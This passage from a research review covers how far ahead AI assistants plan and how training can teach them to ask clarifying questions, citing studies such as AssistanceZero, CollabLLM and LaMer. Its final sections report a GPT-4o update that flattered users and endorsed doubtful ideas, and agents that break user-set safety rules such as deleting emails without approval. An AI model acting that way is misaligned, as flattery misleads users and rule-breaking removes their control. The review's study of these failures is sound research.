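These guarantees are of little use for short deployments. The full formulas also include logarithms and the number of actions. If each player has two actions and the unstated constants are 1, the bound on regret exceeds the 63% share until about 260 million rounds without a shared code, or two million with one. An assistant that will do two hundred tasks could perform far better than the bound, but the theory gives no guarantee that it will. A shared code seems more valuable the shorter the deployment,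 and ordinary language presumably provides much of one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of long interactions with a fixed preference, which is closer to how most people with settled tastes would use an assistant.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistance game in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns both players 1 point, and each wrong change loses them 1 point.

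The assistant, AssistanceZero, learns what the person wants by watching them. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then simulates different sequences of actions, estimates their rewards from these predictions, and chooses an action that leads to good results. If the person removes a block from a wall that the assistant has built too high, the assistant can infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

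Laidlaw and colleagues set γ to 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 actions. An episode can last 1,500 steps, but a block placed 100 steps from now has only 0.6% of the weight of one placed immediately. The assistant can still do well because, like the one Fern and colleagues studied, it learns by watching, without giving up any reward.

The planning horizon also doesn't explain why AssistanceZero outperformed PPO, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the same γ for both. PPO is a standard method that learns directly from rewards without separately predicting the goal. With a simulated person, the best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. In a separate test, AssistanceZero built 25% of the house with its memory and nothing useful without it. That test left γ unchanged, so it doesn't show whether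 a longer horizon would have helped.

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. But they already had a blueprint to follow, so the study doesn't show how well the assistant would help someone who was still deciding what to build. Each training episode also used a new house, so training didn't reward AssistanceZero for learning anything about a person that would be useful only in the next episode.

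## Choosing how far ahead to plan when the preference model is poor

The calculations so far mostly assume that the assistant's probabilities are right. A real assistant works from estimates, and errors in those estimates matter more the further ahead it plans. If the estimates come from very little data, this can be a reason to plan less far ahead.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent can earn more reward by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designer uses to judge the results. They call the lower one the guidance discount factor. For example, an agent judged at γ = 0.99 might do better by planning with γ = 0.6.

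### Why planning further ahead can cause overfitting

The agent in their analysis estimates from data what each action leads to. It then follows the policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) that would be best if those estimates were exactly right. Some estimates will be wrong by chance, and when there are many policies to choose from, these errors will probably make one look better than it is, which statisticians call overfitting.

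With a longer horizon, more policies can be optimal. Suppose the agent knows the immediate reward for each action but not what happens next. At γ = 0, only immediate reward matters, so the only policy that can be best is to always take the action with the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, the number of policies that could be best under some belief about what happens next can grow but never shrink. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and the theorem implies that at least 256 of them can be optimal at a high enough γ. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) estimated this growth in randomly generated problems and found it gradual, which makes γ a practical way to control overfitting.

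Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

γ_eval is the designer's discount factor, γ is the guidance discount factor, and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. The agent has n observations of each action in each state. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from giving later rewards too little weight, and it disappears when γ = γ_eval. The second term is the loss from errors in the estimates. It shrinks with more data and grows with γ, so the best γ is usually between 0 and γ_eval.

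The bound is too loose to show which γ is best. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ_eval is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. The bound's first term is the difference between the two effective horizons, so at γ = 0.9 it is already 100 − 10 = 90. For 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, the bound is lowest at γ = 0 even with 50 observations of every action in every state. More than 5,000 observations of each would be needed for γ = 0.9 to give the lowest bound.

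The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and judged results at γ = 0.99. The agent learned from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions each. The best guidance discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. The losses were also far smaller than the bound suggests, at most about 5 in a typical problem for any guidance discount factor.

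No single γ was best for every amount of data, but the agent could choose a good one by cross-validation. It split its data into three parts, planned with two of them at each candidate γ, and scored the resulting policy on the third. When it chose γ using the average score over the three possible splits, it did nearly as well as with the best fixed γ for each amount of data.

### When the reward is the uncertain part

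This explanation of overfitting assumes that the agent knows the rewards. In the two-style example, an assistant that doesn't know what its user wants can choose the wrong style even at γ = 0, and shortening the horizon doesn't correct that. Jiang and colleagues note that if the rewards could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every γ. They prove a second bound for unknown rewards, using another measure of complexity, but they show only by simulation that this measure rises with γ.

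Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that infer the reward from an expert's demonstrations. In their theory, again, only one policy is possible at γ = 0. This holds only if all the candidate rewards agree on the best immediate action in each state, but a user who wants A and a user who wants B disagree about which action is best.

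Their experiments don't depend on this assumption. They used four kinds of grid world, with a true γ of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The best γ for learning was below 0.99 for every amount of data. It was high with very few demonstrations, fell with a moderate number, and rose again with more. With very few demonstrations, a long horizon helped the agent work out what the expert would do in states it had never seen, so a short horizon isn't always best when the preference model is poor.

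The best choice of γ also depends on how the agent got its data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a lower γ makes an agent more pessimistic about its estimates, and that small data sets, or ones with poor coverage, call for a lower γ. But *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that lowering γ works better when the data cover the possibilities evenly. An assistant that thinks style A is best will have many records of A and few of B, so it may have a greater need for a lower γ but benefit less from it.

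### Why this is a weak argument for a short-sighted assistant

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the data arrive before the agent plans, and the agent's choices don't affect what it learns. But an assistant partly chooses its own data. A short horizon may help the assistant make better use of a poor preference model, but also removes much of its reason to improve the model.

Suppose the designer of the two-style assistant evaluates it at γ = 0.99 but sets the guidance discount factor to 0.6, a typical value in those experiments. This is below the 0.7 at which asking becomes worthwhile, so the assistant never asks. It always writes in style A, which scores 70 on average at γ = 0.99, while asking would have scored 99. The lower discount factor loses 29 of a possible 100 points.

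Cross-validation won't reveal this mistake if the assistant has never asked a question. For an action missing from the data, the agent in the experiments assumes a reward of 0.5 and treats every next state as equally likely, so it can't tell from its records that a question would lead to better drafts. If the records stay poor, cross-validation may keep choosing a low γ, and the assistant still won't ask.

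Raising γ isn't enough to fix this, because the agent treats its estimates as the truth. If it estimates that the user wants A, it assigns no value to asking at any γ. To value a question, it has to account for the chance that the user wants B when it plans.

An assistant that had the right probabilities and could work out the best plan wouldn't need a guidance discount factor lower than the designer's γ, because that plan would already have the highest expected reward at the designer's γ. A lower value can help only if the probabilities are wrong or the assistant can't take full account of its uncertainty. Real assistants probably have both problems, but reducing them directly seems better than shortening the horizon for every decision.

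Sometimes a short horizon loses nothing. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) prove a bound that depends on how much the agent's choice of action can change what happens next, measured on a scale from 0 to 2. At 0, the agent can safely ignore the future, as a recommender system can if today's recommendation has no effect on tomorrow's. Choosing a writing style for separate tasks is much the same. But if the assistant's knowledge counts as part of the state, the choice between asking and drafting scores 2, the maximum, because asking always leaves the assistant knowing the preference and a draft that the user silently rewrites never does.

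Lefebvre and Durand also find that short horizons can work better when the agent sees less of the true state. In a pole-balancing game, the longest horizon was best with perfect sensors, but a shorter one could do better when the sensors were slightly noisy. In their tests on 10,000 random problems, the less the agent saw, the shorter the horizon beyond which the best policy tended to stop changing. However, the agent in those random problems remembered only its latest observation, so it had little reason to gather information for later. An assistant that remembers answers has a reason to look further ahead when it doesn't know what the user wants.

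### Using separate horizons for acting and for learning

An assistant can use different horizons for different decisions. It could use a short horizon to choose today's draft, because the draft hardly affects later tasks. When deciding whether to ask the user about a preference, it could use a horizon as long as the answer will stay useful.

The second decision still relies on estimates that may be wrong, but if the assistant overestimates the value of an answer, it loses at most the penalty for asking, which is 1 here, whereas it can lose 29 if it underestimates that value. A poor preference model is therefore a weaker reason to shorten the horizon for asking than for acting, as long as the assistant doesn't keep asking questions.

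*DORA The Explorer* (Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein, 2018) describes an agent with two discount factors, one for reward and one for exploration. Besides the usual estimate of future reward, the agent keeps an exploration value for each action, which starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the agent gains experience. If the exploration discount factor is 0, this value depends only on how often the agent has taken that action. If the factor is higher, an action stays attractive as long as it leads to other actions the agent hasn't explored.

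In a small test problem, the agent learned faster the higher this second discount factor was, up to the highest value tried, 0.9. In a longer version, agents that used it were the first to learn accurate values, while several that only counted visits failed to. But exploration values measure how unfamiliar something is, not how useful it would be to know, so an assistant built this way might ask about facts that would never change its work. The small test also varied only the exploration discount factor, so it doesn't show that combining a long horizon for learning with a short one for acting solves the overfitting problem.

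Other agents separate the two in different ways:

- *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives an agent extra reward for finding something new and estimates the value of this reward separately, so that it can have its own discount factor. In early tests, agents that received only this reward explored better when it kept counting after an episode ended.
- *Beyond Optimism* (2024) deals with agents that can't always see their reward, for example because a human expert has to provide it. Directed-E², an agent for such problems described in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), has one set of values for the task and another for visiting whatever it has seen least. With enough exploration, it comes to rely on the first set alone.
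- *Agent57* (2020) does the reverse of what asking seems to require. It uses discount factors as high as 0.9999 when pursuing a high game score and as low as 0.99 when exploring. The reward for novelty arrives constantly, while points in the game may be rare.

Agent57 shows that the right horizon for exploring depends on when the reward for exploring arrives. A designer who rewards the assistant immediately for useful answers can use a short horizon, but must work out what each answer is worth. In the two-style example, this reward would have to represent 29.7 points of benefit to later tasks.

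Another approach is to limit how far ahead the agent plans under uncertainty. Finding the best plan under uncertainty is usually impractical because the agent has to consider everything it might come to believe. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, point out that it only has to do this until its uncertainty is gone, after which it can use the ordinary best plan for the situation it has identified. In the two-style example with two hundred tasks, the assistant would work out separately how well it could serve a user known to want A and one known to want B. It would then need only one step of planning under uncertainty to compare asking with guessing.

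Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the number of steps the slowest policy needs to eliminate the uncertainty. If the assistant might never ask and the user silently rewrites its drafts, the information horizon is infinite. Arumugam and Singh suggest considering a smaller set of policies in such cases. The assistant can save more computation by treating near-certainty as certainty, but if it does so too readily, it may settle on a wrong belief and stop learning.

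### How many steps ahead a learner must look

Even if the discount factor gives later tasks full weight, an assistant may not discover during training that questions are useful. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure a difficulty of this kind. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
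2. After each sequence, act at random until the end, and repeat this several times to get an average total reward.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence, then start again from the next step.

The lookahead depth is the smallest k for which this method always picks the best action, given accurate averages. Even at a depth of 1, the agent accounts for later reward, because the random actions continue to the end and all their rewards count. Laidlaw and colleagues combine k with the number of repetitions needed into a single measure called the "effective horizon". Elsewhere in this report, that term means 1/(1−γ).

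They calculated the depth for 155 benchmark problems: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 grid worlds. In 104 of them, about two-thirds, the depth was 1, meaning that the action that looked best when followed by random play was the best action. They then trained PPO on each problem for five million steps.

| | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
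|---|---|---|
| One step of lookahead is enough | 80 | 24 |
| One step is not enough | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the problems with a depth of 1 and 29% of the others. The combined measure also correlated strongly (0.81) with how much training PPO needed on the problems it solved.

The actions in those problems had fixed results, but a question can get different answers. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the measure to random environments. It used the same 155 problems, but with a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would be repeated. One step of lookahead still achieved at least 95% of the possible reward in more than half of them.

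In random environments, the agent has to see what happens before it chooses its next action. The original procedure commits to a fixed sequence of actions, and it solved only 26 of the altered problems. A new method that can respond to each result solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO. An assistant also needs to hear the user's answer before it chooses what to write, because a fixed plan to ask and then write in style A makes no use of the answer.

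### Why random practice makes questions look useless

Neither paper applies the measure to questions. What follows is a derivation from their definitions, not a published result.

Suppose that at each step the assistant can write in style A, write in style B or ask a question, with no discounting. If each question subtracts 1 from the score, an assistant that chooses at random scores 0 on average. It writes two times in three and gets the style right half of those times, which adds 1/3 per step, but it asks the rest of the time, which subtracts 1/3.

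With one step of lookahead, writing in A is worth 0.7 and asking is worth −1. The later steps are random regardless of the answer, so asking appears to bring no benefit, however many tasks remain.

With two steps, the assistant can use the answer once, which raises the value of asking to 0. Writing in A twice is still better, at 1.4. Each further step adds 1 to the value of asking first and 0.7 to the value of always writing in A, so asking first becomes better at seven steps, with a value of 5 compared with 4.9. One extra step is enough only when the penalty for asking is very small. The table shows the lookahead needed when many tasks remain.

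| Cost of the question | Steps of lookahead needed | Possible sequences of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 243 |
| 1 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 3 | 17 | 129,140,163 |

A language model can produce far more than three different messages, so the number of sequences would grow much faster. The finding that one step is enough in two-thirds of the benchmarks probably doesn't carry over to assistants either, because the agent in those problems can see the full state and never has to ask for a hidden fact.

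A pre-trained model can remove this obstacle. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition allows another policy to replace random play, and they tested this on 82 of the benchmarks by starting PPO from pre-trained policies. Their measure predicted the effect on training much better than the alternatives, most of which don't account for the starting policy.

Suppose the pre-trained assistant never asks, but writes in whichever style the user has named, or in A if the user hasn't named one. With T tasks left, asking is now worth T − 1 and continuing to guess is worth 0.7T. One step of lookahead is enough to show that asking is better when at least four tasks remain, and full planning gives the same result.

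The pre-trained model has to keep using the answer in later tasks. If it follows the answer in the current task and then goes back to guessing A, asking is worth only 0.7(T − 1), always less than 0.7T. If it uses the answer in half the tasks, the question is worth asking only when at least seven tasks remain.

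## Training an assistant whose deployment outlasts its training episodes

Companies usually train an assistant by having people, or a model that predicts their judgments, compare possible replies to the same message. A clarifying question gets no credit for the better reply it makes possible later, because the rater never sees that later reply.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this is why language models so rarely ask, with raters preferring a complete answer that assumes too much to a question that leaves the work undone. They didn't test this conjecture on human raters. In their method, the rater answers the question and reads the reply that follows before judging which opening was better. In the two-style example, a question with a penalty of 0.2 then makes the whole exchange worth 0.8, which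 beats the 0.7 for guessing. A question with a penalty of 1 still loses, because the exchange covers only one task.

One experiment tested this with simulated users and real Google queries. Several people had recorded different correct answers to each query, and each answer stood for a user who meant something different. Three small models first learned to ask a question every time and were then trained further on rankings of which questions were better. When a reward model trained on single replies ranked the questions, Llama 3's score for giving each user the right answer fell from 31.5 to 30.9. When the ranking depended on the final answer, the score rose to 36.5. The other two models gained a little from the first kind of ranking and much more from the second. Raters of single replies may therefore undervalue questions in general and also struggle to tell useful questions from useless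 ones.

### Why a model rated on single replies may still ask

A model that imitates human text will sometimes ask questions, because people do. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models to imitate example dialogues about company finances. The models almost never asked about ambiguous queries before this training, but afterwards they chose to ask on 68% and 71% of ambiguous turns. The training used no reward, for later turns or otherwise.

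An instruction can have a similar effect. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, told an ordinary model to ask clarifying and follow-up questions. When the model helped with documents, another language model rated its conversations 62 out of 100 for interactivity, up from 46 without the instruction. But the instructed model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, and one user complained of getting "the same questions over and over".

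Some raters also like questions. If a rater scores a thoughtful question 0.8 and a guess 0.7, training on single replies will teach the model to ask, even if it doesn't plan beyond the current turn. That model would ask as readily on a user's last task as on the first, and would ask even when the answer makes no difference. A high rate of asking is therefore weak evidence that a model takes later reward into account.

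### How CollabLLM scores a reply by what follows

Wu and colleagues' own method, CollabLLM, gives each reply credit for the conversation it leads to:

1. The model writes a candidate reply to the conversation so far.
2. A second language model plays the user, and the two continue for up to *w* more turns. The simulated user knows the goal, such as a finished article, but has instructions to be vague at first, save effort and make occasional mistakes.
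3. A scoring rule rates the whole conversation, including the part before the reply.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 and averages the scores. This average is the reward for the reply in step 1.
5. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

With the three continuations per reply that Wu and colleagues used, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\Big[S_i - \min(\lambda N_i,\, 1) + J_i\Big],$$

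where S is success at the task, N is the number of tokens (pieces of words) the user has to read and write, λ is the penalty per token, and J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement. The reply earns all of this at once, so the learning method itself doesn't need to look ahead. Some proposals for safe short-sighted agents also build the future into an immediate score.

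How much this favors asking depends on what the simulated user does after a bad guess. Suppose the two-style user objects to a draft in the wrong style and then gets a corrected one, and that reading the bad draft and complaining lowers the score by *d*. Guessing A scores 1 − 0.3*d* on average and asking scores 1 − *c*, so asking is better only if *c* is below 0.3*d*. If *d* is 0.5, *c* must be below 0.15. If the user silently rewrites the draft instead, guessing scores 0.7 on average, and asking is better if *c* is below 0.3. A trainer who makes simulated users quick to complain will therefore get an assistant that drafts first, even with the same lookahead.

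Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and tested the result on three tasks with simulated users: writing a document that matches one of 100 published articles, solving 600 coding problems, and solving 200 hard maths problems. They compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask questions. The table shows the results for the version of CollabLLM that kept generating new conversations as it trained.

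| | Original model | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target article (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity: documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity: coding | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity: maths | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues summarize this as 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% better interactivity than the instructed model. Both figures are relative. In maths, for example, a 32% improvement means solving 33 of 200 problems instead of 25. The interactivity gain is partly a result of how the model was trained and measured, because the rating J rewards much the same behavior during training that the test measures, and the judge's rubric gives top marks for asking all the relevant questions.

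Wu and colleagues' comparison of reward rules tests the effect of the horizon more directly. On the document task, they trained with lookaheads of one, two and three turns, and with three rules that scored only the immediate reply. One of those three used CollabLLM's formula with *w* = 0, so it differed only in ignoring future turns. Every lookahead rule did better than the immediate ones on article similarity, length and interactivity. Longer lookahead generally helped, but it also required more computation, so they chose two turns as a compromise. This is good evidence that lookahead matters within a conversation, though it comes from one task and one small model.

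In one example from the coding task, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words but doesn't say how to split it. One reply provides code based on several unstated assumptions, and the other asks the user about them. The code scores higher when replies are rated for helpfulness. If only task success counts, both replies score zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. With two or three turns of lookahead, the question scores far higher.

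The habit of asking carried over to a different benchmark, where the trained model had to recognize ambiguous questions about a passage. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%, so some of the gain came from asking more often whether or not the question was ambiguous.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The instructed model was slower than both. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of CollabLLM kept rising. Two turns of lookahead were apparently enough for a much longer conversation, probably because each reply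 is scored with its own two turns of lookahead. Training would still give no credit to a question whose answer becomes useful only six turns later. One participant complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

### Rewarding the question or its result

Simulating the future takes a lot of computation, but a trainer can instead reward the assistant's questions directly. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave a small model one reward for putting its reasoning and its question in the right format, and another for the quality of the question, as judged by a larger language model. They gave no reward for completing the user's task. Even so, success on simulated bookings of hotels, restaurants and the like rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

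They also trained the model on pairs of finished dialogues, one that succeeded after a question and one that failed without it. This version reached 45.7%, but its results varied enough between runs that this is indistinguishable from the 46.2% reached by rewarding the question. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that their reward includes no penalty for unnecessary questions, so in other settings a model might learn to ask too many. That didn't happen in their test, but the training and test dialogues came from the same source.

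In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalize an agent's questions according to how much effort they require from the user. Their simulated user has a precise description of a task but gives the agent only a vague version. If the precise description answers all the agent's questions, the agent gains 0.05. The agent loses 0.1 for each question the user thinks about but can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that makes the user do extra work, such as reading code. If a solved task earns 1, a question of the last kind is worth asking only when it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. If the answer would also help with ten later tasks, a gain of about five points on each would be enough, but the training never counts those tasks.

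Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the parts of a program that need fixing, and penalized it for asking questions. Training raised the share of vague requests on which it asked a question from 50% to 100%, and it still seldom asked when the request was precise. Its accuracy score rose from 38.6 to 56.3, and the share of sessions that demanded little of the user rose from 44% to 76%. A version rewarded only for finishing the task was about as accurate, at 56.8, but only 42% of its sessions demanded little of the user.

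The effect was less clear with real people. In 100 sessions per agent, 33 programmers gave the trained model an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the model it started from and 3.79 for GPT-5. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people found the number about right in 79%. But it fixed the problem in 71% of sessions, barely more than the original model's 70%, and its questions were more demanding than those of either other model. It had evidently not learned from the simulated users how much effort real people would need to answer them.

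A different approach rewards completeness rather than success or good wording. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts with a full profile of someone's taste in films and deletes it one fact at a time, from specific to general. It then trains a model to ask the question that would restore each deleted fact. The model learns to ask about genres before directors, and it reconstructs profiles better than before. This teaches it to learn about a person for use beyond the current request, which few of the other methods do. But it is trained to restore every fact in the profile, whether or not that fact would change a recommendation.

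### Learning to use the answer

Models seem to learn when to ask faster than they learn to use the answer. In Su and Healey's experiment, the two models learned to ask on about 70% of ambiguous turns, but when they did ask on those turns, their final answers were correct only 28% and 18% of the time. Across clear and ambiguous turns, accuracy after correctly choosing whether to ask rose by only 5 and 10 percentage points. Adding written-out reasoning to the training examples didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

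Some of these failures came from poor questions, since the simulated user gave a useful reply only if the model asked about the right thing. A model could correctly decide to ask and still learn nothing. The benchmark also covers only finance, where a final answer often requires a calculation. Still, Zhang, Knox and Choi had found something similar in 2024. Their models did better when a separate copy wrote the final answer than when one model handled both steps. Llama 2 scored 32.8 with two models and 28.7 with one.

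Suppose the two-style assistant applies an answer on only 28% of tasks and otherwise guesses A. Knowing the preference is then worth 0.084 per task rather than 0.3, so a question with a penalty of 1 takes twelve tasks to justify instead of four. Until the assistant gets better at using answers, lengthening its horizon may mostly make it ask more questions.

### Letting later episodes count

So far, each training episode has been one conversation, so training doesn't reward the assistant for what it might do for the same person next week. Meta-reinforcement learning can fill this gap by training an agent on short series of episodes, each set in one environment, such as one maze or one user. The agent remembers earlier episodes in the series when it starts a new one. Because rewards from later episodes count towards earlier choices, the agent can learn that a poor first episode is worthwhile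 if it makes the others better.

Training of this kind can also teach an agent not to explore. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) gives the example of a bandit problem in which one arm always gives more reward than the average arm but less than the best. An untrained agent that finds a better arm doesn't reliably go back to it, so trying other arms lowers its total reward. Training therefore discourages exploration, and the agent never gets the practice it needs to exploit what it finds. Random practice made questions look useless to the two-style assistant for the same reason.

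Their solution, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploiting policy is trained to maximize its score in one episode, given what earlier episodes revealed. The exploring policy is rewarded only when the exploiting policy then does better than before. After training, a search finds how many exploratory episodes to run before switching permanently to the exploiting policy. In the bandit problem, First-Explore scored 127.7 on average, compared with 56.1 for a standard meta-learning method and 123.3 for Thompson sampling. In two maze-like problems, it scored roughly six and ten times as much as the best standard method.

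An assistant could have one policy for asking questions and another for writing drafts. However, the question policy doesn't account for the reward lost by exploring, so it might ask for information no matter how much reward is lost. The lost reward would affect only the number of exploratory episodes, unless the designer also penalized each question.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied meta-learning to a small language model, in a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. The return credited to attempt *n* is

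$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)},$$

where g is the reward within one attempt and γ_traj is a discount factor applied between attempts. At the default of 0.6, the three attempts have a total weight of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96. If they were three tasks for the two-style user, the assistant would learn to ask only if the question cost less than about 0.59.

The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary method, which trained on the same number of attempts but treated each one separately.

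| Success rate | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (finding a product online) | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected from an agent that gives up reward to learn. A higher γ_traj wasn't always better. Minesweeper benefited from about 0.9, while 0.6 worked best on the other two.

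LaMer trains a single policy on total reward, the approach that failed in Norman and Clune's experiments. It probably succeeded because a pre-trained language model can already make some use of what it reads, so exploring helps from the start. The test was also lenient, because a series ended at the first success and a wasted attempt mattered only if the agent never succeeded later. A person who brings an assistant three different tasks wants all three done well, and the published results don't show whether LaMer's later gains would make up for its weaker start in that case.

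*MAGE* (2026) rewards improvement instead. The reward for each episode is its score minus the previous episode's score. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last episode's score, because every earlier score is added once and subtracted once. That suits practice for a final match, but an assistant trained this way could neglect every task except the last without losing any reward. *MAGE* does discount between episodes, which gives the first episode some weight, but a designer who wants every task done well should probably reward the scores themselves.

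### Measuring exploration in a live system

Recommender systems face a similar choice between showing what people already like and trying something less certain. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, ran live experiments over three months on a short-video platform with billions of users. Exploration often looks useless or harmful in ordinary tests, which compare users given the new system with the rest. Its main benefit is that good new videos find an audience, and then everyone can see them, including the comparison group.

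To prevent this, Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only a particular 5% of the videos. One group's system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos, while the other group had the normal system. A video was no longer eligible for the reserved slots once it had enough positive reactions, and only reactions after that point counted. With exploration, 119% more videos passed 100 reactions within a week, and 59% more passed 1,000. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000, one million and ten million reactions rose by 48%, 51% and 54%. The weekly gap kept widening, partly because creators in the exploring group made more successful videos.

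These experiments explored videos rather than users' tastes, so they don't show that asking users more questions would be worthwhile. Their design would still be useful for testing a shared assistant. If one employee's answer about house style improves everybody's documents, a test that compares employees within the company will show only that the employee lost time. The company would have to compare whole teams with separate memories. Su and colleagues also report that a larger pool of discoverable videos improved users' long-term experience, and exploration is worth its short-term loss only if that link holds.

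### When the assistant overlooks what it has learned

An assistant may also fail to apply an answer that is already in its history. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* with 103 scenarios. In each, a user sets a safety rule, such as never deleting an email without approval, then talks about other things and later returns to the task. The long histories ran to about 6,000 tokens, well within what current models can read.

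When the user repeated the rule on returning, GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of the tasks safely and another 1.0% while breaking the rule. When the rule was only in the long history, it completed 76.3% safely and 12.4% while breaking the rule. After a short history, repeating the rule made almost no difference. Having to recall the rule hurt all seven models tested more when the history was long, and safe completion by the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 82.5% to 47.0%.

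A model that overlooks a safety rule could easily overlook a stylistic preference too, though the two are different. A rough estimate of how often each model would apply the two-style user's answer is its safe completion rate without the reminder divided by its rate with it, which is 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.57 for Qwen3.5-4B. If an assistant applied the answer that often and otherwise guessed A, a question with a penalty of 1 would still need only four tasks to be worth asking at GPT-5.5's rate, but six at Qwen3.5-4B's. The answer may help even less in later tasks because the history keeps growing.

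Shen and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy. When the user states a rule, a language model extracts it and the situations it applies to, then adds the rule to the latest message when such a situation comes up. For Qwen3.5-4B, this step alone raised safe completion from 47.0% to 76.3%. With a second step that checks actions before they happen, GPT-5.5 reached 94.0% and broke no rules. Similarly, in Jiang and colleagues' experiments with LaMer, agents that kept only their written reflections did better on all three tasks than agents that also kept full records of earlier attempts.

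### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a deployed assistant trained too heavily on users' immediate reactions is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

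A second account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

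A thumbs-up, like a comparison of single replies, comes before the user can know how well the advice worked, so it can reward agreement even when a question or an objection would have served the user better. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of a short horizon. Feedback given after the same delay by a better judge might not have produced a model that flattered users.

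### Choices for the trainer

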